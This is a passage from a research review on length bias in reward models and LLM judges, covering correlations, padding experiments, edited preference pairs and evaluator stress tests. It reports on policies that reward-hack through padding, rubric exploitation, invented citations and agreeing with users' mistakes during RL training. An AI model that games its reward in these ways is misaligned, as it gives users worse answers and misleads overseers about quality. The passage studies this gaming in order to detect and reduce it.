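The pattern in the margins is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because any scorer that relies on length will produce large positive margins when people prefer the longer answer and large negative margins when they prefer the shorter one, whatever caused it to rely on length. As a more direct test, the researchers also removed the easy examples and retrained on roughly the half of each dataset with low margins. The correlation fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, and accuracy fell on all three.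 Easy examples may therefore explain much of the effect on Stack, but on WebGPT, where the effect was strongest, the reward model learned nearly the same dependence on length without them.

### Newer reward models and the shape of the curve

Length still predicts the scores of more recent reward models. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons. Its scores on the RM-Bench benchmark had a Pearson correlation of 0.533 with length. In the training data, the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens with their prompts included, compared with 707 for the rejected ones. Li and colleagues infer that standard training can produce a preference for length even when the data contain none. The averages don't quite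 establish that, because a few very long rejected answers could raise the rejected average even if the longer answer won most comparisons.

Their remedy uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike Pearson's correlation, it is zero only when the two are independent, so it also detects curved relationships. During training, a small classifier learns to predict from the reward model's internal representations of two answers whether the preferred one is longer. The reward model learns to predict preferences while giving this classifier as little information about length as possible.

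The method reduced the correlation on RM-Bench to 0.468, the lowest of any method in the comparison. Length accounted for 28% of the variance in scores before the change and 22% after it (the squared correlations), so most of the association remained. Even so, a policy trained with PPO against the new reward model wrote shorter responses, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754 for the baseline. Its average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 66.2%, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained against a popular public reward model. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect longer answers that deserved their higher scores. Removing information from the internal representations may also have changed the scores in other ways, so the improvements can't be credited to the change in correlation alone.

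Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model on about 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data, then trained a small network to predict the reward model's scores from token count alone. The predicted score rises almost linearly up to 100 tokens and more slowly and unevenly from 100 to 200, with no clear trend beyond that.

On this curve, a policy that usually writes 80-token answers would gain a lot by writing more, while one that usually writes 250-token answers would gain almost nothing. How easily a policy can exploit the reward model through length could therefore depend on how long its answers already are. But the curve pools responses to different prompts, so its steep start may partly reflect prompts whose responses are short and score poorly for other reasons. The flat end is also less certain if few responses in the data were that long.

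On held-out comparisons in the same study, the larger of its two standard reward models agreed with people 80% of the time when people preferred the longer answer and 59% when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of all comparisons and the shorter in 40%; the remaining pairs were equal in length. These figures imply that the reward model chose the longer answer in about 64% of the unequal pairs, while people chose it in 59%.

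*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess answers about images, uses this difference in accuracy as its measure of length bias. Here the difference is 21 percentage points. This measure has an advantage over a correlation, because a scorer that favours longer answers exactly when people do has no difference in accuracy and so no measured bias. But it treats the labels as correct, so it can't detect a length bias that the scorer shares with the annotators.

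### LLM judges in 2026

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether LLM judges still favour longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including frontier models of early 2026, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the verdict, and the largest correlation was 0.010. They conclude that audits using standard pairwise prompts no longer need to emphasise length, though they warn that they tried only one prompt template and one measure of bias.

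Zarei and colleagues used the same kind of correlation and found an average of +0.25 across four judges. They had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then had the judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. Norman and colleagues also tested two of these judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, and found correlations of 0.010 and 0.002. The choice of judges therefore can't be the only reason the two studies' results differ.

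The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A longer summary can include more of the article, and when two summaries are otherwise very similar, a judge has little besides length to compare. The near-zero results on MT-Bench are still surprising. The judges there matched between 79% and 85% of the human verdicts, excluding ties, so if people had favoured longer answers, the judges' verdicts should show some of that preference. Correlating the human verdicts with length would show whether MT-Bench lacks the pattern or the measurement missed it.

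Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise their summaries until almost all were within 10% of a target word count. The longer summary now won 57% of decided pairs, and the correlation fell to +0.16. The average length gap between winning and losing summaries fell from 13 or 14 words to about one. This gap shrank by more than 90% while the correlation fell by only about a third, because the revisions also reduced the variation in length, and a correlation divides by that variation.

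Rubrics can also produce strong correlations when most of their weight is on items that require content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined answers to medical questions and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.51 between length in characters and the share of the rubric that an answer satisfied. The correlation was 0.53 for items that require something to be present, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, and about zero for items that require something to be absent, such as an invented claim. Items that require content made up 90% of the rubric's weight, so the total score rose with length.

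These correlations are not directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues. The eight answers to each prompt came from eight stages of one training run, during which average length almost tripled, so anything else that improved with training would also correlate with length. The contrast between the two kinds of item is more informative, because both correlations use the same answers. This contrast suggests that a developer could find a likely source of length dependence by reading the rubric before scoring any answers.

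The correlation also varies widely between judges and tasks. *Judging the Judges* tested five judges, whose preferences ranged from clearly favoring padded answers to slightly favoring concise ones. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), correlations between length and an LLM judge's scores were at most 0.15, and their sign changed from task to task. Answers that earned the top score of 7 were shorter than those that earned a 6, a pattern that a single correlation coefficient would not show.

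### What a fixed set of responses can establish

A static audit can show that length and reward are associated in one set of responses, but not why. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted a reward model's scores against the logarithm of length for 4,000 responses from one fine-tuned model and found that the two rose together. They argue that length is a confounder because annotators' preference for long answers affects the training labels along with their judgement of quality. The plot is consistent with that explanation, but it would look much the same if longer responses scored higher because they contained more useful detail.

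The right correlation is not necessarily zero, since people sometimes explicitly ask for long answers, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who finds a correlation of 0.4 needs to estimate the correlation a good scorer would produce on the same responses before deciding whether 0.4 is too high.

A static audit also can't show what training will do. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for corrections to a reward model. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction, true reward and audit responses, and differ only in the starting policy. After training, the correction has raised true quality in two of the cases and failed to raise it in the other two. In one case of each kind, another unwanted feature, such as overconfidence, has also changed. Every statistic computed from the audit responses is identical in all four cases, including statistics that use each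 response's true reward. The proof assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the starting policy, as they do in standard reward-model benchmarks.

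## Changing length while holding content fixed

Editing a long answer and scoring it again can show whether it would have scored as well at half the length, which a set of finished responses can't show. A reward model is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so if the score changes after an edit, the edit caused the change.

Ordinary responses rarely differ in length alone, because a longer answer usually contains more content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes natural responses as a narrow surface in a space with one axis for content and another for length. Moving along the surface changes both, so changing only one means leaving the surface and writing an answer that people and models would seldom produce.

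Like the two answers about exercise, an original answer and its edited version differ in more than length, so the score may rise because of added detail or fall because of an added mistake. Lengthening the same answer in several ways helps isolate the effect of length. If repetition, filler and slower explanation all raise the score, length is the most likely common cause.

### Padding correct answers to mathematics problems

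Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose solutions can be made much longer and still be correct. They had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with instructions to explain each step thoroughly, add context and keep the same answer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

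The researchers tested five reward models. Four ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Three of these belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and the fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth model is an older one from OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa. For each problem, the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise version of the correct solution and then the verbose version. The incorrect solution stayed the same, so any change in the result comes from the rewrite.

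| Reward model | Chose concise correct over incorrect | Chose verbose correct over incorrect | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length. Its accuracy rose to 84% only because the correct solution was now longer. A verbose incorrect solution would probably have outscored a concise correct one just as easily, though the experiment did not test such pairs.

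The four newer models instead favored shorter answers. AllenAI's model chose the incorrect solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise, and 44% of the time when it was verbose. The dislike of padding often outweighed correctness, though a mild one would be harmless. Fein and colleagues suggest that the developers overcorrected when they curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers.

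The drop may also have come from errors in the longer solutions. The rewriting model was small, and the researchers report no check that its rewrites stayed correct. If some of the added explanation was wrong, a good reward model should have given those solutions lower scores.

A second experiment makes mistakes less likely to be the main cause. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal representations of the verbose correct solutions and of the concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "verbosity direction". They removed this direction before the model computed its scores. For three of the four newer models, this closed about three-quarters of the gap between concise and verbose accuracy and barely changed accuracy on concise solutions. AllenAI's model, for example, rose from 56.2% to 75.5% on verbose solutions. If mistakes had caused most of the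 drop, removing the direction should not have restored so much accuracy, unless the direction also partly reflected those mistakes. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing it closed only about a quarter of the gap, so mistakes may still be the main cause there.

### The same reward models on unedited answers

Fein and colleagues also scored the responses in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat, and computed Spearman correlations between score and length. All five correlations were positive, including those for the four models that had penalised padding. They separately averaged within-prompt Pearson correlations, using 64 responses that a small Llama model generated for each prompt.

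| Reward model | Effect of padding, in points | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, within prompts | GSM8K, within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

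Part of the disagreement may come from pooling, since the RewardBench 2 figures mix responses to different prompts. But even within a single prompt, a scorer that penalises padding can show a positive correlation between length and score. Suppose it gives three points for each relevant fact and subtracts one point for every 100 words. Answers with one, two, three and four facts in 100, 200, 300 and 400 words score 2, 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1 because the longer answers contain more facts. Adding 300 words of padding to the last answer lowers its score from 8 to 5.

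The edit also made the solutions much longer than usual. The same model's ordinary solutions averaged fewer than 200 words, and a reward model might give higher scores for extra explanation up to 250 words but lower scores for it at 477. A correlation over ordinary solutions would mostly reflect the effect at shorter lengths.

Among the newer models, the pooled correlation is a poor predictor of how a model treats padding. AllenAI's model has a higher correlation than Skywork-Llama-8B (0.369 against 0.267) but penalised padding more than three times as heavily. The within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval are better predictors. They rank the five models in the same order as the edits do, even though the edits used mathematics and AlpacaEval contains general instructions. The within-prompt correlations on GSM8K, which has the same kind of problem as the edits, do not reproduce that order.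 With only five models, three of them from one family, the match on AlpacaEval could be luck. The AlpacaEval correlations also have the wrong sign for three of the models, which have positive correlations there but penalise padding on mathematics.

The pooled correlation can be a misleading measure of whether removing the verbosity direction worked. For DeBERTa, which had favoured long answers, the RewardBench 2 correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For AllenAI's model it rose from 0.369 to 0.441, because the intervention removed a penalty on length. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have concluded that the intervention made AllenAI's model worse, although the model had become much better at choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones.

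### When longer answers deserve their scores

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split response quality into two parts to explain why longer answers often win. The first, desirability, covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the response, and it usually grows with length. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the response is given the instruction. They assume that a judge's view of quality rises with the sum of desirability and information mass.

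They tested each part separately, using GPT-4 both to write answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and to judge them. GPT-4 compared each new answer with its ordinary answer to the same instruction, so a win rate of 50% means no preference.

In the first experiment, Hu and colleagues tried to hold information mass steady while changing desirability. They prompted GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or filled with broad, unrelated detail, and each kind had a win rate well below 50%. Answers written to be logical or relevant won more than half the time. In a condition close to a pure test of length, the researchers pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information. The result won less than half the time. GPT-4 therefore did not reward length in this form, but subtler padding might still have worked, since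 repeating the whole answer is an obvious defect.

In the second experiment, Hu and colleagues asked for either concise or detailed answers, with no other quality requirement. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Information mass was also highest in the detailed answers and lowest in the concise ones, and it rose with word count across GPT-4's answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly because longer answers contain more information.

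Their human ratings are stronger support for this than the entropy measurements. Twenty-five researchers and technology professionals judged the same pairs.

| Type of answer from GPT-4 | Win rate with human raters | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% |

People favoured detail too. GPT-4 rated both the concise and the detailed answers about four or five points higher than people did, whereas a judge with more length bias than the human raters should have rated the concise answers lower than they did and the detailed ones higher. When the answers came from two other models, GPT-4's scores relative to the human raters' were again higher for the concise answers than for the detailed ones. On these comparisons, at least, a judge whose scores did not rise with length would have disagreed with people.

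A common statistical correction for length treated missing content as if it were only brevity, which raised the concise answers' win rate from 16.0% to 35.2%, more than three times the human figure.

Hu and colleagues also compared answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five bands, each 200 words wide, and matched each test answer with a reference from its own band. Human raters preferred the detailed answer to its matched reference 56.0% of the time, and the concise answer to its reference 29.6% of the time. Both figures are closer to 50% than before, so much of the original difference came from length or the content that accompanied it. The comparison can't separate the two, since a 500-word reference has more content than a 150-word one.

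The reference answers also show where extra length stops helping. GPT-4 compared each band with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% for those averaging 708, then fell to 67% at 913 words. Entropy rose throughout. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, since very long answers can become inconsistent. That may be right, but they didn't measure desirability separately. A theory with two components can explain a rise by one and a fall by the other, so it makes a risky prediction only if both are measured independently.

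Entropy is also a weak substitute for useful information, because a digression adds to it as readily as a relevant fact does. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer with several hundred words of reasoning, while human raters preferred a much shorter one. The extra information was of little use, and GPT-4's preference for it looks more like length bias.

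Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten public reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise answers the lowest. This is compatible with the penalty for padding that Fein and colleagues found, because GPT-4's detailed answers covered more of each topic, whereas the mathematics rewrites gave the same answer to the same problem. The ten models also did not include any of the four newer models in the mathematics experiment.

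### Building edited pairs on a large scale

Training data rarely comes with a measure of useful information, so Kim and colleagues tried to separate content from length by editing the answers. They took a public collection of about 700,000 labelled comparisons and sorted the answers into five length bands. They kept comparisons in which the preferred answer was in a longer band than the rejected one, dropped those with the most extreme differences, and sampled 50,000 of the rest.

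GPT-4o-mini then made two kinds of edits. Content-fixed edits changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, for example by adding or cutting filler, repeating or removing sentences, or paraphrasing. Length-fixed edits kept the answer in roughly the same length band but changed its substance, for example by removing details or substituting different information. This produced about 945,000 edited pairs.

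Kim and colleagues tested for length bias by checking whether changing an answer's length flipped a reward model's preference. When the model scored a long answer A above a short answer B, they rewrote A to match B's length, or B to match A's, while trying to preserve the answer's meaning. They then scored the pair again, and the preference had flipped if B now scored higher. They made several such edits for each pair and counted the pair as biased if more than half of the edits flipped the preference. By this measure, a reference reward model with three billion parameters was biased on 47.4% of pairs.

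The researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, where length bias is most likely to appear, so that figure does not apply to preference data in general. Flips can also have causes other than length. If A and B had nearly equal scores, a slight change in wording could reverse their order. Paraphrases of the same length would give a baseline for how often that happens.

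The edits may also have removed content. Cutting a 400-word answer to 150 words loses detail unless most of the answer was redundant, and a reward model that then prefers B may be responding correctly to that loss. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to reject edits that changed the meaning, but it removed fewer than 1% of the content-fixed pairs. Either GPT-4o-mini shortened the answers with very little loss of content, or the classifier missed small losses.

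The researchers then used the edited pairs to retrain reward models. Where shortening A had flipped the preference, they labelled B as better than the shortened A. They also trained the models to rank each original answer above a version of the same length with worse content. For testing, they selected comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, in which people chose the answer that was at least two bands shorter. The original reward model matched people's choice in only 24.9% of these comparisons, and the retrained one matched it in 49.3%.

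Random guessing would give 50% agreement. The retrained model had lost most of its preference for long answers, but this test gives no evidence that it had learned to recognise better content. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, where random guessing would also score about 50%, was 50.6%, compared with 48.6% before. Even so, a policy trained with PPO against the retrained model wrote answers that were 45% shorter on average than a policy trained against the original, and its win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. This improvement would not have been expected from the benchmark accuracies.

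### Checking that an edit preserves meaning

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, edit a policy's outputs during training to detect gaming, their term for reward hacking. Their Evaluator Stress Test does not test length directly. Its format edits change markup, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keep the token count within 5% of the original. The method still shows how to check edits more carefully and how an edit-based test compares with tracking a correlation.

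For each output, the test makes five format edits and five content edits, which paraphrase the text or extract its key information. It averages how far each kind lowers the judge's score and then computes

G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends more on presentation than on content, and the test flags outputs with G above 0.6. In one legitimate summary, format edits lowered the score by 0.08 and content edits by 0.15, so G is 0.35. In a case of format exploitation, format edits lowered the score by 0.31 while content edits raised it by 0.12. G is then about 1.6, although the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1.

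Every edit has to pass two automatic checks. The first compares numerical representations of the original and edited texts and requires a similarity above 0.85. The second uses a model trained to predict whether one text implies another, and requires each version to imply the other with a probability above 0.7. About 94% of format edits and 92% of content edits passed. People who reviewed a sample agreed that the meaning was preserved in 87% of cases.

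The false-alarm rate was 18.3% when format edits failed these checks, compared with 6.2% at the standard thresholds. Stricter thresholds lowered it to 3.1%, but the test then missed more gaming. Most failures came from heavily compressed summaries, which supports the concern about shortening long answers in Kim and colleagues' data. Requiring content edits to preserve meaning is also a problem, because such edits measure the judge's sensitivity to wording, and a judge that is highly sensitive to content should hardly react to them.

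To evaluate the method, Akter and colleagues trained models of two sizes on four tasks: summarisation, following instructions, safety and refusals, and long answers with citations. The models trained on scores from one of two LLM judges, and the researchers sampled outputs at ten points in each run. Three human raters then annotated 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 for each task, and found gaming in about 17% of cases. The labels cover gaming of any kind, so they can't show how often length was the cause.

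The paper reports that 74.2% of flagged cases were gaming (precision) and that the method found 78.6% of all the gaming (recall). It gives the same figures for summaries judged by GPT-4 alone, but fuller tables give 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for all 1,200 cases. At the lower figures, the method would find about 154 of 205 cases of gaming and raise about 61 false alarms. Both sets of figures are for three detectors combined: the stress test, a tracker of the correlation between judge and human scores, and a check on the validity of reasoning.

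The correlation tracker checks whether the correlation between the proxy reward and human ratings is weakening. With GPT-4 as the judge on summaries, that correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the ten checkpoints. The full system had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.734, compared with 0.694 without the stress test and 0.706 without the tracker. The difference is modest overall, but the two methods catch different kinds of gaming, as this comparison of recall shows.

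| Kind of gaming | Stress test alone | Correlation tracker alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistakes | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Changing a response's format doesn't change whether its claims are true, so format edits rarely expose false claims. The tracker can detect when human ratings stop rising with the judge's scores, but it can't identify the feature responsible, and it requires human ratings. A length edit would have the same strengths and limits as a format edit. It could show that a judge rewards padding, but it would miss a policy that had learned to invent citations without changing the length of its responses.

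Akter and colleagues also tried to detect gaming from response length alone, and their results are hard to reconcile. Length ranked a randomly chosen case of gaming above a randomly chosen legitimate one with probability 0.534, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which makes it almost useless as a warning sign by that measure. Yet the same baseline had a precision of 52%, about three times what guessing would achieve when 17% of cases are gaming, which suggests that length is a crude but helpful sign.

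## What happens when models are trained against length-correlated rewards

Policies trained on rewards that rise with length usually write longer responses. When Singhal and colleagues ran PPO against the three reward models whose length correlations they had measured, mean response length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened responses on all three datasets, though by less. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe similar growth under plain GRPO with a reward model.

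### How much of the reward gain came with length

To measure how much of the improvement in reward came from longer responses, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average after. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bin by the number of responses in it, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

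Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 responses are short and score 1.0 on average, and the other 20 are long and score 2.0. After training, 20 are short and score 1.1, and 80 are long and score 2.1. The mean reward rises by 0.7, from 1.2 to 1.9, but the mean reward for responses of the same length rises by 0.1. This non-length gain is about 14% of the total, and the rest comes from the shift towards long responses.

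| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, only 2.0% of the improvement remained when comparing responses of similar length. This figure is uncertain because few length bins contained responses from both before and after training. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on a run with three times the KL penalty, whose responses averaged only 120 tokens and overlapped more in length with those from before training. The share of the improvement not due to length rose to 15.1%, mainly because the total gain had shrunk to 0.20. The gain not due to length was still only 0.03.

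The share on Stack may be high because responses there were already close to the 256-token limit before training, so the policy had little room to raise its reward by writing more.

The name "non-length" is also slightly misleading, because this method attributes a gain in reward to length even when the longer answer scores higher for including another useful fact. For example, one WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the policy wrongly answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed why a magnet can't separate glass, cups, or sand and salt. The answer became both more correct and more padded, and length bins can't distinguish the two changes.

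### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained policies with the reward

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

Here len(y) is the response length and L is a target length, set to 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. On WebGPT, a 156-token response scores 1, and a response of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The formula does not use the question or the content of the response.

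The researchers evaluated each policy using AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which compared the policy's responses with those of the starting policy. As a baseline without training, they also sampled eight responses from the starting policy and kept the longest.

| Win rate against the starting policy (mean tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
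| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the trained reward models. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the differences between the top two rows are too small to matter.

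On a pessimistic reading, the reward models had learned little beyond length. On WebGPT, training with a reward model built from nearly 20,000 human comparisons gave results indistinguishable in this evaluation from training with a one-line length formula. But the formula also reflects some human judgement, because the researchers chose target lengths that made the responses longer without making them too long.

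A more favourable reading is that the starting policies wrote too little and moderate lengthening helped. The simulated annotators' possible length bias can't explain the whole result. On RLCD, the longest of eight samples averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of the time, while the length-only policy averaged 98 tokens and won 64%, so training must have changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive answers. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were worse without the penalty, which fits that explanation. On Stack, picking the longest sample worked nearly as well as training, so neither a real benefit nor a biased evaluator can be ruled out.

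The two readings are compatible. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the reward model wrote answers almost twice as long as the length-only policy's and won only two percentage points more often. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but the reward model kept giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which evaluators stopped preferring them.

### When the length reward runs for longer

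Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, obtained a much worse result from rewarding length. They built proxy rewards from simple, readable features and checked which combination could reproduce the judgements of a strong 34-billion-parameter reward model. This model served as the "gold" reward, a substitute for the true one. They trained policies with PPO for up to 5,000 steps and measured both rewards every 500 steps on 805 prompts. They counted a design as successful if the gold reward kept rising along with the proxy.

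The simplest proxy tested was the number of words divided by 100. In training with this proxy, the gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily while the proxy reward kept rising, which is the typical pattern of reward hacking.

They then multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences that were unique, which discourages repetition. Next, they multiplied it by the similarity between the response and the question, as measured by a text-retrieval model. The final design kept this formula for open-ended questions. For closed-ended ones, such as how many films there are in a series, it dropped the length term and rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead.

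| Proxy reward | Rank correlation with gold, Anthropic data | Rank correlation with gold, AlpacaFarm data | Mean tokens, Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 351 |
| Length and non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 285 |
| Length, non-repetition and relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 305 |
| Different rewards by question type | 0.99 | 0.97 | 243 |

These correlations are between the proxy and gold rewards at successive points in training. Adding relevance improved the correlation even though responses became slightly longer. The best design still nearly doubled average response length from the starting policy's 126 tokens, so responses can grow much longer while the gold reward rises steadily.

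Kim and Seo attribute the conflict with the earlier result to training time, since Singhal and colleagues mostly ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps and never for more than 400. That is plausible, but the rewards also differ. Singhal and colleagues' formula penalises responses that exceed a target length, while Kim and Seo's proxy increases with every additional word. Training on Singhal and colleagues' formula for 5,000 steps would show which difference matters more.

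The gold reward isn't a complete measure of quality either. The AlpacaFarm starting policy scored 34.9 on a collection of standard language tasks. Training on the gold reward model reduced the score to 17.3, and training on length alone reduced it to 7.4. The design that varied the reward by question type left the score at 34.9.

Other evaluations gave conflicting results for the length-only policy trained on Anthropic data. On one small benchmark, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the starting policy's 67.5% of the time, but the policy's MT-Bench score fell from 3.9 to 3.4. Its responses also became much more repetitive, and the share of relevant sentences dropped from 86% to 77%. A developer who relied on the small benchmark would have concluded that rewarding length worked well.

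### Rubrics and the incentive to include more

A rubric can encourage length without mentioning it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes early experiments in which a policy wrote research plans and a frozen copy of the starting model graded them against detailed rubrics. The plans grew much longer, which the researchers attributed to the incentive to cover more rubric items and to LLM judges' bias toward longer text. They then capped the length of the plan but not of the reasoning that preceded it.

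*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to tell whether a judge misapplied a rubric or the rubric left something out. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with GRPO. In some runs a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which rubric items each response satisfied; in others, a stronger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as the training reward.

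Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. It probably understates exploitation, because an item doesn't count if even one panel member accepts it.

| | Weak judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, medical | Strong judge, science |
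|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in response length | 4.1 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

Within each subject the runs differed only in the training judge, so the weak judge's errors probably caused part of the growth in length. Responses also grew much longer under the strong judge, so errors in applying the rubric can't be the whole cause. Some of the difference between runs could be chance, because the researchers had the computing budget for only one run per configuration.

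In the medical run with the strong judge, average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Satisfaction of items that require something to be present rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of those that require something to be absent fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across 4,000 pairs of prompts and checkpoints from this run, length correlated only with satisfaction of the first kind of item. The researchers write, "we do not establish causation", and suggest testing the link by changing the weights of the two kinds of item or adding penalties for specific faults.

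A panel of three models preferred the trained policy's longer answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

These ratings may lean against long answers. The instructions make conciseness one of five criteria and tell the judges to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate gets a lower mark. Something close to this seems to have happened, since within prompts, satisfying the "must be present" items correlated at 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims but almost not at all with the share of claims that were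 incorrect. Counting errors is defensible in medicine, since a patient could act on any of them, but a lower mark on this scale doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has become less accurate sentence by sentence.

### Does shortening the answers repair them?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the role of length more directly. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using the total points for the items an answer satisfied as the reward. They then scored the model for coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The coverage score uses detailed rubrics like those in training, while the appropriateness score uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that the training never included, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

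Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the original. When told "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Coverage also rose and appropriateness fell in every repeated run and in a larger model.

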